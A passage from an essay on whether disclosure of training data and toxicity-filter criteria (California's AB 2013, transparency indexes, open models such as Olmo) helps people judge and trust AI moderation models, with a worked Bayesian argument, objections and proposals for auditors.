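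Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block the law. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court hadn't published a decision by 28 November and that the duty remained in force. California's lawyers argue that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. They also stress that the law requires only high-level descriptions. A description general enough to protect every secret will seldom explain a bias, so the second argument weakens the first.

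### Transparency scores and open models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual comparison of developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop could be due to changes in the companies and practices it covered. The index also finds that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but reveal little about their methods or about overlap between training and test data. Without information about overlap, toxicity test results such as Llama-3's score on HateCheck are harder to interpret.

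A transparency score measures how much a company discloses, so it can't show what the company's filter counts as toxic. A company could get credit for publishing an unreasonable toxicity filter in full, but would get none for a sensible filter it kept secret. The score is more useful for finding developers whose filters people can check.

Olmo, the family of open models behind OLMoTrace, gives outsiders the best access. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the models' training data, code and weights, so researchers can look up what a filter did and retrain a model without it. They need the code as much as the data because a filtered corpus doesn't show what the filter removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's banned-word list on AAE only because they had a version of the corpus made without the list.

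| Disclosure | Sources | Filter rule | Instructions to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | One dataset by name, the rest by kind | Kinds of filter | No |
| OpenAI's California summary | By kind | No | No |
| Fully open model | Complete text | Yes, from the code | Only if the datasets' makers published them |

Even a completely open model doesn't directly reveal its criterion for toxicity, because the criterion isn't written down in the training corpus. If a closed model judged which of two answers was better, the published preferences show its choices but not its reasons. Researchers would still have to run the tracing and retraining experiments, which nobody has yet done for a toxicity direction. They could run them on an open model, but not with only a list of training sources.

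### Why origins might matter for trust

Many people use a moderation tool without knowing anything about its training data. The argument that they need to know more goes like this:

1. Relying on a model's verdicts about new kinds of text requires some reason to think that its criterion will work there.
2. The model's past verdicts fit several criteria, which would treat some new texts differently.
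3. Knowing where the criterion came from makes some of these criteria more likely than others.
4. So knowledge of origins can supply a reason for trust, or for distrust, that past verdicts can't.

A model's past verdicts can fit more than one criterion for toxicity, which is the problem of underdetermination. Information about how the model was trained can make one criterion more likely than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news site is considering a moderation model whose past verdicts fit "contains a listed word" and "attacks a person" equally well. The site's editor then learns that the developer told its raters to mark all profanity as toxic. She thinks this instruction is four times as likely if the model follows the first criterion as if it follows the second. Her odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 in favor of the first criterion, so she now thinks there is an 80% chance that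 the model will flag a slur even when it is only quoted.

She could instead have tested the model on the five comments where the two criteria disagree. Even if the model follows its criterion only nine times in ten, five verdicts matching "attacks a person" would favour that criterion by about 59,000 to 1. Starting from odds of 4:1 against it, the final odds would be about 15,000 to 1 in its favour, so a few well-chosen tests can outweigh considerable suspicion about origins.

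The argument therefore shows only that knowing where a model's notion of toxicity came from can help justify trust, not that trust always requires it. Tests and evidence from the model's internals can help too. Knowing the origins matters most when nobody knows which test to run. An editor who has never considered dialect won't write a contrast pair about it, but if she learns that a filter removed pages in African American English far more often than other pages, she will know to test how the model treats that dialect.

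### Objections

One objection is that ordinary testing is good enough. If a model gets a share *q* of comments wrong, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* random comments is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With *n* = 3,000, this probability falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 0.1%. A perfect result on 3,000 comments would therefore be strong evidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, whatever the model's training data contained. That may well be enough evidence for a site whose comments stay much the same.

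But the guarantee covers only average performance on comments from the same source. Suppose one comment in 2,000 is a harassment report quoting a slur, and the model gets all of them wrong. A random sample of 3,000 comments has a 22% chance of containing no such reports, and if it contains none, the model could still get a perfect score. Testing extra harassment reports would solve this, but testers would have to suspect the problem already. The guarantee also stops applying when the developer updates the model or the site starts using it for a different community.

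It is reasonable to demand more from a model than from a human moderator. Trust does not always require knowing where a judgement came from. People trust a moderator without asking where her sense of rudeness came from, and her account of her own reasons may be inaccurate too. But they have other grounds for trusting her. She grew up among people and has been on both sides of an insult, so others can roughly predict how she will judge a new case. Her employer can give her guidelines, and a colleague with a different background can hear an appeal. A single model, however, may judge millions of comments with the same blind spot. Where human judgements feed into a system at scale, researchers do investigate their origins, as Sap and colleagues did when they asked raters about their politics and attitudes.

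A philosopher might object that calling a criterion wrong because it has a bad origin is the *genetic fallacy*. The 4chan experiment supports this objection, because adding posts from a hateful forum made models better at identifying hateful statements by the raters' standard. A company that rejected such a model because of where its data came from could end up with a worse moderator.

The argument from origins treats a criterion's origin as evidence of which criterion the model applies, not of whether that criterion is right. C4's word list, for example, was originally meant for autocomplete suggestions. That origin gives no reason to expect the list to identify rude pages correctly, but the list might still do so. If informed judges agreed with a model on a wide range of contrast pairs, the origin of its criterion would no longer matter much.

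Disclosure also has drawbacks. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* reports that many companies regard how they select and clean data as a trade secret, and xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. People who want to post abuse could also use a published filter rule to evade the filter. So far, though, companies have mostly made the trade-secret argument in general terms. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge found xAI's claims too abstract but accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets.

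Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison works as a reply to claims about secrecy, since a label doesn't reveal the recipe. But in one of their own examples, researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset by searching the dataset itself, and a summary of its sources would not have revealed the material. A better compromise for toxicity might be to publish the criteria and let only auditors see the data. The criteria are short and probably not what gives a company its advantage.

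### What developers and researchers could do now

Publishing the criteria would take little work. Developers could name each toxicity filter with its version and cut-off, and report how much text it removed from each dialect. They could also publish the exact question they asked raters, since raters in Sap and colleagues' experiment answered differently when asked about offence to "anyone" than when asked about offence to themselves. If a model judged the text, developers could publish its name and instructions.

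The criteria would also need version numbers. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that providers of scoring services number their models and announce updates, and that researchers publish the date on which they scored each text. They suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, all the earlier results need rescoring. A chatbot developer could do the same by running a fixed set of comments through each new release and publishing the verdicts that changed.

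Contrast pairs would make good control comments, as long as some stay secret so that developers can't train on the answers. An independent group could hold the secret pairs and replace a few each year. People who speak the relevant dialects should help write the contrast pairs.

A closed developer could rank the pages in a sample of its real corpus by their influence on the model's notion of toxicity, then check the ranking by retraining a small model. If it committed to the method and the contrast pairs in advance, it could publish the results without releasing the pages. Outsiders would still have to trust that the small model resembles the large one and that the developer reported every run.

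Auditors could check that, and Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give them access without leaking a company's secrets. Auditors could write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run those tests on the real ones. For unrestricted access, auditors could work on secure computers at the developer's offices. Such arrangements have precedents in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements. How to build interfaces that are both secure and flexible enough for this is still an open research problem.

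Casper and colleagues note that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see. The AI Office can now demand documents that show whether a company complies with its duties under the AI Act. It's less clear that a rater guideline for rude language would count as such a document, because the published summary only has to describe the training content. Adding two questions to the summary template, one about the rule for removing toxic text and one about the instructions to raters, would remove that doubt for every provider.
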